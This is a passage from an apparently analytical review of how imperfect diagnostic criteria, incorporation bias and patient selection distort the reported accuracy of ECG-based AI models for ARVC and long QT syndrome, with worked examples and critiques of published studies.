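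apparent sensitivity = (320 + *w*) / 450

apparent specificity = (450 + *w*) / 550

| Overlap of the errors | Both miss | Both falsely diagnose | Agreed positives (of 450) | Agreed negatives (of 550) | Apparent sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed as far as possible | 0 | 0 | 320 | 450 | 71% / 82% |
| Independent | 4 | 9 | 333 | 463 | 74% / 84% |
| Shared as far as possible | 40 | 60 | 420 | 550 | 93% / 100% |

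The model is the same in every row, with a true sensitivity and specificity of 90% each. In the last row, it misses the same 40 patients as the criteria, and the criteria also wrongly diagnose all 60 of its false positives as affected. It therefore flags no one whom the criteria classify as unaffected, so its apparent specificity is 100%.

Apparent specificity exceeds the true 90% when *w* is above 45, and apparent sensitivity does so when *w* is above 85. Between those values, apparent specificity is too high and apparent sensitivity is too low. (Subtil and colleagues' summary table gives the sensitivity threshold for both measures, but the values here follow their equations.) Researchers cannot determine *w* from the data because they do not know which agreements are shared mistakes. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) therefore reports a best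 and a worst case for models scored on labels produced by a language model.

Even a moderate overlap between a test's errors and those of the reference standard can inflate the test's measured sensitivity. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which 20% of patients have typhoid and the reference detects only half of them but gives no false positives. A new test with a true sensitivity of 80% has a measured sensitivity of 80% if the two tests' errors are independent, but 96% if their results have a correlation of 0.4 among patients with typhoid.

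BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 test, probably missed more infections than the study behind its US emergency authorisation reported. The study compared it, as a test for a viral protein, with PCR, which detects viral genes, and the rapid test missed 15.4% of the people PCR found to be infected. PCR also misses some infections, mainly when the swab picks up no virus, and a rapid test on a second swab from the same place will usually miss those too. Obradović assumes that PCR detects 90% of infections and never gives a false positive. Out of 100 infected people, the rapid test would then miss about 14 of the 90 PCR detects and most of the other ten. Obradović estimates that it missed between 20% and 24% of infections.

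Labels written by software can also distort measured accuracy. *False Confidence* (2026) tests a model that outlines the bones of the neck on medical scans. On 76 images, the model's outlines scored 0.897 for overlap with outlines drawn by experts, where 1 is a perfect match. The same outlines scored 0.973 against those of a second model trained partly on the same expert examples. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst age groups shrank from 2.7 points to 0.6, enough to reverse the conclusion about whether the model performs differently across age groups. A researcher who takes ARVC or LQTS labels from automated ECG readings runs the same risk.

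### Comparisons that come out wrong

In the 1,000-patient example, the model is as sensitive as the criteria and more specific. If its errors are independent of the criteria's errors, its measured sensitivity is 74% and its measured specificity is 84%, while the criteria, measured against themselves, would score 100% on both. A program that copied the criteria, including their false diagnoses, would therefore score higher than a perfect model. Obradović notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acknowledges in its guidance that a study of this kind can never show a new test to be better than its reference.

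When errors are independent, the model's measured scores understate its accuracy. The model and the criteria disagree on 204 patients, and the model is right about 117 of them. Of the 87 patients counted as false positives, 36 have ARVC, and of the 117 counted as missed cases, 81 do not. Of the 580 patients the model classifies as negative, 540 (93%) do not have ARVC, but the published negative predictive value would be 80%.

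Published accuracy figures can also rank a worse model above a better one when the worse model shares many of the criteria's errors. For example, a second model with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80% each might miss 80 diseased patients, including 30 of the 40 whom the criteria miss, and raise 120 false alarms, including 70 in people whom the criteria also misdiagnose. It would then agree with the criteria on 380 positives and 490 negatives, giving a measured sensitivity of 84% and specificity of 89%. The better model, whose errors are independent of the criteria's, scores 74% and 84%.

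Apparent sensitivity alone can make the worse of two models look better, even when all errors are independent. A model with a true sensitivity of 92% and specificity of 95% would have an apparent sensitivity of 75%. A model with a true sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 80% would have an apparent sensitivity of 76%, because some of its extra false positives are people whom the criteria also wrongly diagnose. Its apparent specificity would still be lower, at 75% compared with 89% for the first model.

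Changing the labels can also change the conclusion of a trial. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), people graded 50 knee X-rays with and without help from an AI. AI help raised the odds of a correct answer by 23% when measured against the dataset's original labels, a statistically significant gain. The gain was smaller and less consistent against a new reference from independent radiologists. The unaided readers' accuracy, averaged over sensitivity and specificity, rose from 60% to 76% with the new labels, though the new reference did not cover quite the same images. If the AI had learned from labels like the original ones, readers who followed its advice would have repeated some of the errors in those labels and been scored as correct.

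### The same tests in a different clinic

Prevalence affects a model's apparent accuracy even if neither the model nor the criteria change. In a clinic where only 100 of the 1,000 patients have ARVC, the criteria correctly diagnose 90 of them and wrongly diagnose 135 others. Most of the diagnosed patients therefore don't have ARVC. A good model correctly leaves most of these misdiagnosed patients unflagged, which lowers its apparent sensitivity.

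| Patients with ARVC, per 1,000 | Model with true 90% / 90% appears to have | Perfect model appears to have |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42% / 89% | 40% / 99% |
| 400 | 74% / 84% | 80% / 93% |
| 700 | 85% / 73% | 93% / 78% |

A hospital with few cases would report that the model finds 42% of them, and a hospital with many would report 85%. A reader might conclude that the model does not transfer between hospitals, although its true accuracy is the same in both. In the first row, the imperfect model appears more sensitive than the perfect one.

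If the experts' verdicts in the Bosman study were correct, a perfect ARVC model scored against the 2010 criteria would have an apparent sensitivity of 86% (59 of 69) and a specificity of 98% (331 of 338). This distortion is mild, but it would be severe among the 513 relatives in whom Hofman and colleagues tested the 1993 Schwartz score. A model that correctly classified every relative as an LQTS carrier or non-carrier would have an apparent specificity of about 64%, because 167 of the 469 relatives the score labels as controls are carriers.

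### What happens to the AUROC

The AUROC, the share of case-control pairs that a model ranks correctly, depends on the labels too. The example has 450 × 550 = 247,500 pairs of one reference-positive and one reference-negative patient, and they fall into three groups:

- In 183,600 pairs both labels are right, and the model ranks the pair correctly as often as its true AUROC says.
- In 3,600 pairs both labels are wrong, so the model loses whenever it is right.
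- In the other 60,300 pairs, both patients are diseased or both are healthy. If the errors are independent of the model's score, the result is a coin toss.

Sun, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-based Nonparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve Analysis*, describe the labelled groups as mixtures of this kind. Adding up the pairs gives:

apparent AUROC = 0.5 + (PPV_R + NPV_R − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

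PPV_R and NPV_R are the predictive values of the reference, here 80% and 93%. With these values, a true AUROC of 0.95 appears as 0.83, and a perfect model reaches only 0.86. In the clinic with 100 cases, a true AUROC of 0.95 would appear as 0.67. Since the formula shrinks every model's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same factor, independent errors in the reference do not change the ranking of models compared on the same patients.

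That rule can fail when the model and the criteria make the same errors. If the criteria miss a diseased patient and the model also gives him a low score, he is counted as a control and his low score looks correct. Enough such patients can raise the apparent AUROC above the true one. For a test that gives only yes or no, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. When the example model's output is reduced to yes or no, its true AUROC is 0.90, but its apparent AUROC is 0.79 if its errors are independent of the criteria's errors and 0.97 if the two share as many errors as possible.

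In *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations*, McHugh, Snyder and Yager (2019) simulated the independent case with 100 diseased and 100 healthy patients. When they made a random 5% of the reference diagnoses wrong, the AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.940. The formula predicts 0.93, well within their margin of error. They also calculated that, with a 5% error rate in the reference, regulators who required a measured sensitivity or specificity of 99% would reject a perfect test more than 99.999% of the time.

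The study then used real data on a blood test for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AUROC was 0.887 in the 290 patients whose diagnosis was unanimous and 0.818 in all 447 patients, including those on whom the experts disagreed. Adding random label errors to the unanimous group at the estimated rate gave 0.815. This close match does not prove that wrong labels caused the drop, because patients on whom experts disagree are usually harder to diagnose with a blood test too. The study also came partly from Immunexpress, the company that makes the test.

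### Wrong labels in training

So far the model has been fixed and only its score has changed. Label errors also affect what a model learns, since a network estimates the chance that a patient receives the label. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give the relation between that chance and the true probability of disease, *q*:

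chance of the label = (1 − *m*) · *q* + *f* · (1 − *q*)

Among people with this ECG, *m* is the fraction of diseased people the criteria miss, and *f* is the fraction of healthy people they falsely diagnose.

If the errors are random, *m* and *f* are the same for every ECG. With the reference in the example, *m* is 0.10 and *f* is 0.15, so the chance of the label is 0.15 + 0.75*q*. That is 0.90 for a patient certain to have ARVC and 0.15 for one certain not to. These numbers are wrong as probabilities of ARVC, but they are still higher for patients at higher risk. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on sorting signals from gamma-ray telescopes, summarises the theory: the best possible score can be learned from such labels, and the only difficulty is choosing the threshold. According to *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019),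 training for a high AUROC on such labels leads to the same best model as training on clean ones.

A model can be more accurate than the diagnoses it learned from, but researchers will not see this if they test it against the same criteria.

When the criteria's errors depend on the ECG, a network trained on their labels can rank patients' risk in the wrong order. Suppose patients with inverted T waves in V1 to V3 have a 60% chance of disease, and the criteria identify 95% of those with the disease but also misdiagnose 30% of those without it. Patients with another pattern, typical of left-sided disease, have a 70% chance of disease, but the criteria identify only 30% of those with it and misdiagnose 2% of those without it. The chance of being labelled as diseased is then 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 69% for the first pattern and 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 22% for the second. The network therefore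 learns to give the second group a much lower risk, even though more of them have the disease. More training data labelled the same way would reinforce this error.

Menon and colleagues prove that errors of this type do not change the ranking if, roughly, they are most common in patients whose true status is most uncertain and rarer towards either extreme. Misreading a QTc near 460 by 10 milliseconds may come close to this pattern, since it changes the labels of borderline patients only. The errors caused by the lack of left-sided rules in the 2010 criteria do not fit it, because they affect people with advanced and fairly obvious disease.

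Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, added artificial errors to outlines of brain tumours on MRI. The networks performed fairly well with unbiased errors but poorly with biased ones. Random errors still do some harm because training sets are finite and large networks can memorise wrong labels. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, compared ten methods designed to withstand label errors on seven medical image datasets. The methods performed substantially worse when errors were frequent or came from real annotators.

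Average accuracy can also hide which patients the errors affect. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) took five clinical datasets and flipped 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive labels to negative, much as the 1993 Schwartz score labels some carriers negative. Even with a training method that accounts for label errors, nobody could tell which individual patients the model would get wrong.

### Is agreement with the experts enough?

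A doctor might reply that a clinical tool only needs to agree with the experts. The full ARVC work-up requires an MRI, a 24-hour recording, a family history and a specialist to interpret them together. A model that predicts from one ECG whether a patient would meet the 2010 criteria after the full work-up could help a general physician decide whom to refer. For this purpose, "meets the criteria" is the target condition, so the criteria are correct by definition, and 74% and 84% are the model's true figures. It is also hard to establish whether a living patient has the disease, whereas an expert verdict is available for everyone.

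This is a good argument for a referral aid, provided that its developers describe it as one. The argument fails if they claim that the model detects ARVC. Treatment helps people because they have the disease, whether or not they meet the criteria. The 36 patients whom the model correctly flags have ARVC even though they don't meet the criteria, but a developer who aims only for agreement with the criteria will try to stop the model from flagging them.

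The reference standard also changes when experts revise their criteria, as they did in 2023, and it depends on who applies them. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) cites a breast pathology study in which a model's measured accuracy depended heavily on who was on the reference panel.

Experts can agree on a diagnosis and still be wrong. McHugh and colleagues distinguish random noise, which appears when doctors judge the same patient differently, from bias, which may go unnoticed because every doctor follows the same flawed rule. For example, before 2023, two careful cardiologists using the same criteria could both have cleared a woman with a ring of scar in her left ventricle and no other finding.

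*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026), which is about classifying bone marrow cells, points out that the usual accuracy measures assume that the expert labels are correct, but it does not conclude that correctness cannot be assessed. More modest names for the results would help, such as "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement", which McHugh and colleagues use when the reference is uncertain. The FDA's guidance is looser. Obradović explains that it lets a study report "sensitivity" and "specificity" against the accepted reference standard even if that standard is imperfect.

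## Models judged by criteria that already include the electrocardiogram

Researchers usually test ECG models for ARVC against criteria that include ECG findings, so the same information goes into both the test and the reference standard. This overlap causes incorporation bias, which makes sensitivity and specificity look too high, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a review of study design. The review describes a study of X-rays and CT scans for detecting faulty shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The researchers counted a shunt as faulty if surgeons decided to operate on it, but surgeons normally look at the scans before they decide.

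Shared errors usually can't be detected from the data. Incorporation is easier to examine because the criteria are published, so anyone can work out how much of a diagnosis depends on the ECG.

### How much of the diagnosis comes from one ECG

Definite ARVC requires four points, counting two for each major finding and one for each minor finding. The table shows how many of these points a single resting ECG can provide, excluding any arrhythmia it records.

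| Criteria | Points needed | Most that one resting ECG can supply |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 criteria for ARVC | 4 | 4: inverted T waves in V1 to V3 (2), epsilon wave (2) |
| Schwartz score, 2011 | 3.5 | 5.5: QTc of 480 ms or more (3), T waves that alternate (1), notched T waves (1), slow heart rate (0.5) |
| 2023 European criteria | 4, with at least one finding from a scan or biopsy | 3 for the right ventricle: inverted T waves in V1 to V3 (2), epsilon wave (1) |

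Under the 2010 criteria, a ten-second electrocardiogram can be enough for a definite diagnosis. A QTc of 480 milliseconds with notched T waves gives 4 points on the Schwartz score, which has meant a high probability of LQTS in every version since 1993. In the later version that includes the gene test, that QTc alone is enough.

The problem is smaller under the 2023 criteria of Corrado and colleagues, which require a structural or functional finding, but one minor finding is enough to meet this requirement. A patient with inverted T waves, an epsilon wave and abnormal movement in one part of the right ventricular wall has definite disease, with three of the four points from the ECG. Abnormal wall movement is also the MRI finding that the Johns Hopkins specialists most often failed to confirm.

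*An atypical case report of an arrhythmogenic cardiomyopathy in a 70-years-old patient* describes a patient with 7 points under the 2010 criteria: 2 for right ventricular findings on MRI, 2 for epsilon waves, 2 for T waves and 1 for arrhythmias. Without the points for epsilon waves and T waves, which come from the ECG, the total is 3 and the diagnosis is borderline.

To see how far this can raise a model's score, imagine a clinic with 1,000 patients, where 30% have inverted T waves regardless of whether they have ARVC or any other finding. The clinic still diagnoses ARVC by the 2010 criteria.

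| Points from other findings | Patients | With inverted T waves | Meet the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 600 | 180 | 0 |
| 2 or 3 | 250 | 75 | 75 |
| 4 or more | 150 | 45 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 225 |

Of the 225 patients who meet the criteria, 120 (53%) have inverted T waves, compared with 180 of the other 775 (23%). A model that detected only inverted T waves would have an AUROC of 0.65, even though the T waves are unrelated to the disease in this example. In real patients they are related to it, so both the bias and a real effect contribute to the AUROC, which alone does not show how much is due to each.

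### The Johns Hopkins model

*Improved diagnosis of arrhythmogenic right ventricular cardiomyopathy using electrocardiographic deep learning* (2024), by Carrick and colleagues at Johns Hopkins, describes a neural network trained to predict from the ECG which patients would meet the 2010 criteria. All 688 patients had come to the hospital for evaluation of ARVC, and 329 of them (48%) met the criteria. The team trained the network on 551 patients and tested it on the other 137. One part of the network, a variational autoencoder, learns to compress each raw ECG recording into a short list of numbers from which the trace can be rebuilt, and a classifier turns those numbers into a probability of meeting the criteria.

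The team also tested the model on 167 people with a pathogenic or likely pathogenic ARVC variant, whom the American health system Geisinger had found through its MyCode gene-sequencing programme. Seventeen of them (10%) had ARVC. The paper reports c-statistics, which equal the AUROC for a yes-or-no diagnosis.

| | Johns Hopkins | Geisinger carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Referring cardiologists, reading the ECG | 0.53 | |
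| ARVC expert, reading the ECG | 0.85 | |
| Model | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Model plus the non-ECG criteria | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The AUROC of 0.87 is good evidence that the model can predict who will meet the 2010 criteria after a full work-up at this hospital. It is weaker evidence that the model detects ARVC, because a simple test scores nearly as well. Quansah, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning models enhance detection of arrhythmogenic right ventricular cardiomyopathy*, analysed the same 688 patients. The T wave in V3 was inverted in 248 of the 329 patients with ARVC (75%) and in 40 of the 359 without it (11%). Classifying patients by that T wave alone would give an AUROC of about 0.82. When the T wave is inverted in V3, it is usually inverted in V1 and V2 too, and inversion in all three leads supplies half the points needed for the diagnosis.

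Quansah and colleagues also trained a model on ECG measurements that doctors had recorded, such as intervals and inverted T waves, and it reached 0.884. Its inputs seem to include the number of extrasystoles in 24 hours, which a ten-second ECG cannot show. When they shuffled one measurement at a time among the patients, accuracy fell most for the T wave in V3. This could happen whether the model had learned only which T waves the criteria count or had learned to recognise the disease, since ARVC does invert T waves.

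The comparison with the expert is more informative than either score alone, because the expert and the model were scored against the same labels, but their scores differ very little. With 137 test patients, a standard formula puts the 95% confidence interval for the model at roughly 0.81 to 0.93. The published interval of 0.86 to 0.89 is much narrower, perhaps because it reflects repeated runs of the model or several ECGs per patient. The results suggest that the model and the expert predict the criteria about equally well, and do not show that either is better.

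The 0.53 is a poor guide to the skill of ordinary cardiologists. These doctors had referred the patients because they suspected ARVC, in many cases presumably because of the ECG. They mostly did not refer patients whose ECGs they found reassuring, so the group contains few of their correct negative readings.

The 167 Geisinger carriers were found through gene sequencing, so nobody had picked them for a suspicious ECG, and the model still ranked them fairly well. The Johns Hopkins result lacks this strength. However, the Geisinger labels depend more on the ECG. The variant counts as a major finding, so each carrier started with two of the four points needed for a diagnosis. If the team applied the 2010 rules as written, any adult carrier with inverted T waves in V1 to V3 and no complete right bundle branch block had ARVC by definition, so flagging this pattern could not produce a false alarm.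 The sample also has only 17 cases, for which the same formula gives an interval of about 0.67 to 0.93.

The two highest scores, 0.94 and 0.90, are the least informative about the model. The non-ECG criteria are part of the label, so a combined score that includes them already contains part of the label. In the invented clinic, ranking patients by their non-ECG points alone would give an AUROC of 0.96. Adding the T waves would raise it to 1.00, even though the T waves there have no diagnostic meaning. Measuring the model's contribution requires comparing the combined score with the score from the non-ECG criteria alone.

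### Does a hard test make up for it?

Carrick and colleagues conclude that the model can tell true ARVC from conditions that mimic it and from relatives and carriers who are only at risk. They base this on testing people who are harder to tell apart than ARVC patients and healthy volunteers. Every Johns Hopkins patient had been suspected of having ARVC, and every Geisinger carrier had a relevant variant. The model also kept much of its accuracy in the second population, which it probably would not have done if it had learned quirks of one hospital's recordings.

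Comparing patients with ARVC to other patients is a real advantage over using healthy controls, but the difficulty of the test depends on what the other patients had. Quansah and colleagues list alternative diagnoses that include sarcoidosis and myocarditis, but also fainting from a drop in blood pressure, athlete's heart and idiopathic extrasystoles. Sampognaro and colleagues reviewed a series from the same clinic in which most of the patients without ARVC had little wrong with their hearts. Many of these people probably have a normal ECG between episodes, so only a minority of the comparison group tests whether the model can tell ARVC from diseases that resemble it.

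Using a difficult comparison group does not change the labels either. For example, a woman may have 600 harmless extrasystoles a day from the outflow tract, inverted T waves in V1 to V3 (as 4% of healthy women do), and a QRS complex that ends slightly late. These findings give her 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 points under the 2010 criteria, enough for definite ARVC, and all of them come from electrical recordings. If the model flags her, the study counts that as correct.

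### Reproducing a rule

Some models are meant to reproduce the criteria, so overlap between their inputs and the criteria is not a fault. The best example is *Towards automatic classification of cardiovascular magnetic resonance Task Force Criteria* (Bourfiss, Sander and colleagues, 2022), in which a Utrecht team automated the measurements behind the MRI criterion. To measure the volume of the right ventricle and the share of blood it ejects, a technician traces the ventricle on a stack of MRI slices. Tracing both ventricles takes about 25 minutes. The team trained a network to draw the outlines, using scans from 70 people, and tested it on 157 others: 37 patients with ARVC, 66 relatives at risk and 54 people in whom doctors had ruled it out.

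The network made many of its errors in the slice nearest the base of the heart, where the border between the ventricle and the atrium is hard to see. The team therefore simulated a technician correcting that slice. With the correction, 156 of the 157 people got the same MRI grade (none, minor or major) as they did from hand-drawn outlines, compared with 149 without it. The remaining person was a woman whose ventricle measured 102 ml/m² by hand and 97 by the network, on either side of the 100 ml/m² limit. Her total fell from 5 points to 4, which was still enough for her diagnosis.

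Two features of the design made agreement easier. First, both methods used the same radiologist's visual judgement of wall movement, so anyone whose wall movement looked normal could not meet the criterion, however badly the network drew the outline. Of the 27 people who met it by hand measurement, 26 kept their grade. Second, the simulated correction copied the slice from the hand-drawn outlines that served as the reference, which is incorporation on a small scale. A different technician would have drawn that slice somewhat differently, and earlier studies found that readers' measurements of the right ventricle differ by 6% to 14%.

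The hand measurement is still the right reference for this task, because the aim is to get the same number while saving a technician's time. Bourfiss and colleagues state that MRI is not a gold standard for diagnosing ARVC. Because the network outputs a volume in millilitres, it remains useful when experts change the cut-offs. A hospital could re-grade old scans with the new ones, as researchers did for 430 patients in *Updated quantitative thresholds for cardiac magnetic resonance*. A network trained to output "definite ARVC" would need new labels and retraining.

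The main model of Quansah and colleagues predicts whether a patient meets the 2010 criteria from 31 inputs, including inverted T waves, extrasystole counts, scar and ejection fraction on MRI, and gene variants. It reached an AUROC of 0.943 but misclassified 21 of the 137 test patients. Because the label is a sum of the criteria's items, a spreadsheet containing all of them would classify every patient correctly. The model made errors partly because some items were missing. For example, the team left out epsilon waves as too subjective and had to estimate the right ventricle's ejection fraction for 31% of patients. Ordinary logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs much as the criteria do, did almost as well (0.935).

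Quansah and colleagues see it as a strength of the model that its most influential inputs match the diagnostic criteria. Any model trained on a label based on those criteria would tend to show this match, whether or not the criteria are right. The model may still be useful when part of the work-up is missing and a doctor wants to estimate the full count.

### Taking the ECG out of the label

Pooling more studies does not remove incorporation bias if they all use the same kind of label. *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation* reviews a practice in traditional Chinese medicine in which practitioners inspect a stroke patient's tongue to assign the patient to a syndrome. The definitions of the syndromes include, or may include, the tongue's appearance. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence very low and concluded that no pooling method can make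 the diagnosis independent of the tongue inspection.

A more direct remedy is to rebuild the label without ECG items. For ARVC, researchers would drop the two categories for recovery and spread of the impulse and count the rest. Marcus and colleagues did something similar in 2010 when they left out probands whose diagnosis depended on the test being analysed. In the invented clinic, this works. The 150 patients with 4 or more points from the remaining categories are still cases, and inverted T waves appear in 30% of them and 30% of everyone else, so the useless sign correctly gets an AUROC of 0.5.

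In real clinics, leaving ECG findings out of the label also removes true cases. Some patients, those with the most abnormal ECGs, would fall below four points. If they have ARVC, the new label counts them as controls, and a model that correctly flags them is scored as wrong. Of the 37 Utrecht test patients with ARVC, 36 carried a pathogenic variant and 25 had a major structural finding, so at least 24 had both and would keep a definite diagnosis without any ECG finding. At Johns Hopkins, at most 218 of the 329 patients with ARVC had a recorded variant, so the share losing the diagnosis would probably be larger.

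Lowering the threshold to three points would bring some of them back, along with people who have only a variant and frequent extrasystoles. It seems better to report the model's score against both labels. The model's true performance may lie outside the range of the two scores, since both labels contain other errors, but a large gap between the scores would show that the model depends heavily on the items it shares with the criteria.

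Neither the Johns Hopkins model nor the models of Quansah and colleagues have such a second score. The closest study for ARVC is *Right precordial-directed electrocardiographical markers identify arrhythmogenic right ventricular cardiomyopathy* (Cortez, Svensson and colleagues, 2017). They looked at patients without the conventional ECG abnormalities, whose diagnosis must therefore have come mainly from other findings, and report that new markers of electrical activity directed towards the right side of the chest could still identify the disease. This supports the idea that the ECG contains signs of ARVC beyond those the criteria count. The study does not measure any model's accuracy in ARVC patients as a whole, because it leaves out everyone with the usual signs.

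The Johns Hopkins data would allow a similar check without any new labels. The T wave in V3 was upright in 81 of the 329 patients with ARVC and in about 319 of the patients without it. If the model can still rank those two groups correctly, it has learned something other than the most obvious sign. If it cannot, most of the 0.87 probably comes from T waves.

For LQTS, the natural replacement label is the gene test, which contains no ECG items. In *A deep learning approach identifies new ECG features*, Aufiero, Bleijendaal and colleagues (2022) trained networks on ten-second ECGs from Amsterdam to recognise patients with a positive gene test. The networks picked up features that doctors had not associated with the syndrome. A network trained on Schwartz scores would have been less likely to learn features beyond the QT interval, because measuring that interval helps predict the score. Even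 a genetic label is not completely independent of the ECG, since many people have the gene test because their QTc was long.

Giving the model an ECG that the same patient had in a different year from the one doctors used for the diagnosis is a weaker remedy. According to *Electrocardiographic features of disease progression in arrhythmogenic right ventricular cardiomyopathy/dysplasia*, epsilon waves and inverted T waves may disappear on later recordings. If they persist, the overlap with the label is the same as before. If they have disappeared, the model may miss a patient whose diagnosis partly rests on signs that the new recording doesn't show.

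### Hiding the ECG from the experts

The test under evaluation can influence the experts who decide the reference diagnosis. A positive result may lead them to search the other evidence harder, which *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls diagnostic review bias. The usual protection is to hide the test result from them. The Johns Hopkins model's output cannot have influenced the doctors, who evaluated the patients between 2011 and 2019, years before the model was published. But they had the ECG itself, and hiding a model's reading of the ECG does little good if the experts have already read the ECG.

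Full blinding would mean giving a panel the scans, the 24-hour recording, the family history and the gene test, but not the ECG. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, the protocol of a study comparing two scans for bowel disease, explains that a panel that sees the index test may give it too much weight, which makes the test look too accurate, but that a panel may reach the wrong diagnosis without it. In ARVC, misdiagnosis without the ECG is a serious risk because ECG changes are among the most important findings and can precede anything visible on a scan.

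The protocol also describes a compromise in which the panel reaches a verdict without the index test, then sees the result and makes a final decision. The METRIC team considered this too slow and labour-intensive for a large trial. ARVC studies are smaller, and the method might be manageable for the 137 test patients at Johns Hopkins. Researchers could score the model against both verdicts and count the patients whose diagnosis changed when the panel saw the ECG. If the panel followed the 2010 criteria, the 70-year-old in the case report would be one of them, moving from borderline to definite.

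## How the choice of patients and controls changes a model's score

A model's sensitivity is an average over the cases in a study and its specificity is an average over the controls, so both change with the people researchers enrol, even if the model and the reference standard stay the same. This is called the spectrum effect. It also affected the 1993 Schwartz score, which detected 46% of carriers among patients with suspicious findings and 19% among relatives.

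Verification can also be incomplete. Researchers often confirm cases with a gene test or an MRI scan but use controls who had neither, so some controls may have the disease.

The choice of controls changes how well T-wave inversion appears to identify ARVC. In the Johns Hopkins clinic, inversion in V3 alone separated ARVC patients from other referred patients with an AUROC of about 0.82. Against healthy controls, the same sign in the same patients would have an AUROC of about 0.86, because healthy people rarely have inverted T waves.

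Referred patients are harder controls because doctors refer people whose findings, often on the ECG, resemble those of the disease. Unselected hospital patients are intermediate in difficulty because some have other heart diseases that invert T waves, but few have the conditions that specialists confuse with ARVC.

### Two ARVC models that scored 0.75 and 0.999

At the Mayo Clinic, Haq, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram for arrhythmogenic right ventricular cardiomyopathy detection*, trained a neural network on a strict set of 77 cases. Every patient met the 2010 criteria and carried a causative variant, which in 56 of them was in PKP2, the desmosome gene most often involved. The controls came from all the hospital's other ECGs, matched for age and sex, with 100 planned per case.

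The test group had 22 patients and 1,256 controls. The network reached an AUROC of 0.75 on the ten-second recording and 0.76 on a single averaged beat. It flagged 17 of the 22 patients and about 466 of the controls (37%).

Haq and colleagues conclude that the model did well at excluding ARVC, since 99.4% of its negative results were correct. But only 22 of the 1,278 people had the disease, so a doctor who called every ECG negative would have been right 98.3% of the time. The model also missed five of the 22 patients, which is a lot for a test meant to rule out a disease.

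The team then repeated the analysis without four of the twelve leads, which add no information because each can be calculated from two others. The AUROC still fell to 0.53 for the full recording and 0.65 for the averaged beat. The published predictive values for this run are consistent with a test group in which about one person in ten had ARVC, compared with one in 58 in the first run, so the patients probably changed too. Either way, the model's score is unstable. With 22 cases, a standard formula gives the AUROC of 0.75 a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.63 to 0.87.

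Sigfstead, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automated Diagnosis of Inherited Arrhythmias*, report an AUROC of 0.999 for distinguishing ARVC patients from controls. They used a Canadian registry with 121 ARVC patients, 268 LQTS patients and 256 controls from 13 centres. The controls had no known inherited arrhythmia, but their ECGs did not have to be normal. The best model combined an existing network trained on 9.1 million ECGs with a new one that processes each lead separately and learns how much weight to give it. The other four networks scored between 0.974 and 0.991 on this task.

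The controls and the make-up of the test set are the most likely reasons for the gap between the two studies. Haq and colleagues matched their controls for age and sex, while Sigfstead and colleagues describe no matching. The choice of cases does not explain the gap, because the Mayo Clinic cases were, if anything, more clear-cut. Of the 121 Canadian patients, 41 had only "probable" ARVC (a grade the 2010 criteria lack, which presumably means borderline), and 47 had no known variant. Pre-training does not explain it either, because a Canadian network trained from scratch scored 0.974. The Canadian team had more patients to train on, about 85 compared with 48. But the Johns Hopkins model in *Improved diagnosis of arrhythmogenic right ventricular cardiomyopathy using electrocardiographic deep learning* was trained on 551 referred patients and scored only 0.87 on others from the same clinic.

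Both teams left out the patients who are hardest to diagnose. Haq and colleagues included only people who met the criteria, and Sigfstead and colleagues excluded anyone with possible ARVC. That grade includes carriers whose other tests are all normal. A family clinic or screening programme would see many such people, but the Canadian study's 0.999 does not apply to them.

The Canadian test set is also small, with 15% of the patients, or about 18 with ARVC and 38 controls. The reported sensitivity of 96.1% is impossible with 18 patients, since 17 of 18 is 94.4%, so the team must have counted recordings. The sensitivities, specificities and accuracies of all five networks fit 154 ARVC and 118 control recordings. That is more than eight recordings per ARVC patient, although the registry average was three. Either the test set happened to include the patients with the most recordings, or some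 recordings were counted more than once.

Repeated recordings of one heart look alike, so they add much less information than recordings of different people. One patient in the registry had 30 ECGs and, if included in the test set, could account for almost a fifth of the sensitivity. Even if the network had flagged all 18 patients, its true sensitivity could be as low as about 82%.

### Four models for long QT syndrome

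Four research groups have trained networks to detect LQTS, each with a different kind of control. Bos, Ackerman and colleagues (2021) at the Mayo Clinic had the largest clinic sample. According to Physician's Weekly, their controls were people whom the same clinic had evaluated for LQTS and discharged without a diagnosis. Jiang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-Augmented ECG Analysis for Screening and Genotype Prediction*, used a Canadian registry, and their controls were people with a negative gene test. Aufiero and colleagues in Amsterdam used people about to have non-cardiac surgery, and kept only those whose ECG the machine's software had labelled normal. Doldi, Plagwitz and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Patients with Congenital and Often Concealed Long-QT Syndrome*, drew controls at random from the internal medicine patients of a hospital in Münster.

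| Study | Cases | Controls | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bos and colleagues | 967 patients with a clinical or genetic diagnosis | 1,092 people evaluated and cleared | 0.900 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Carriers, both probands and relatives | People with a negative gene test | 0.93 in 101 patients from four other centres; 0.81 in 406 patients in Montreal |
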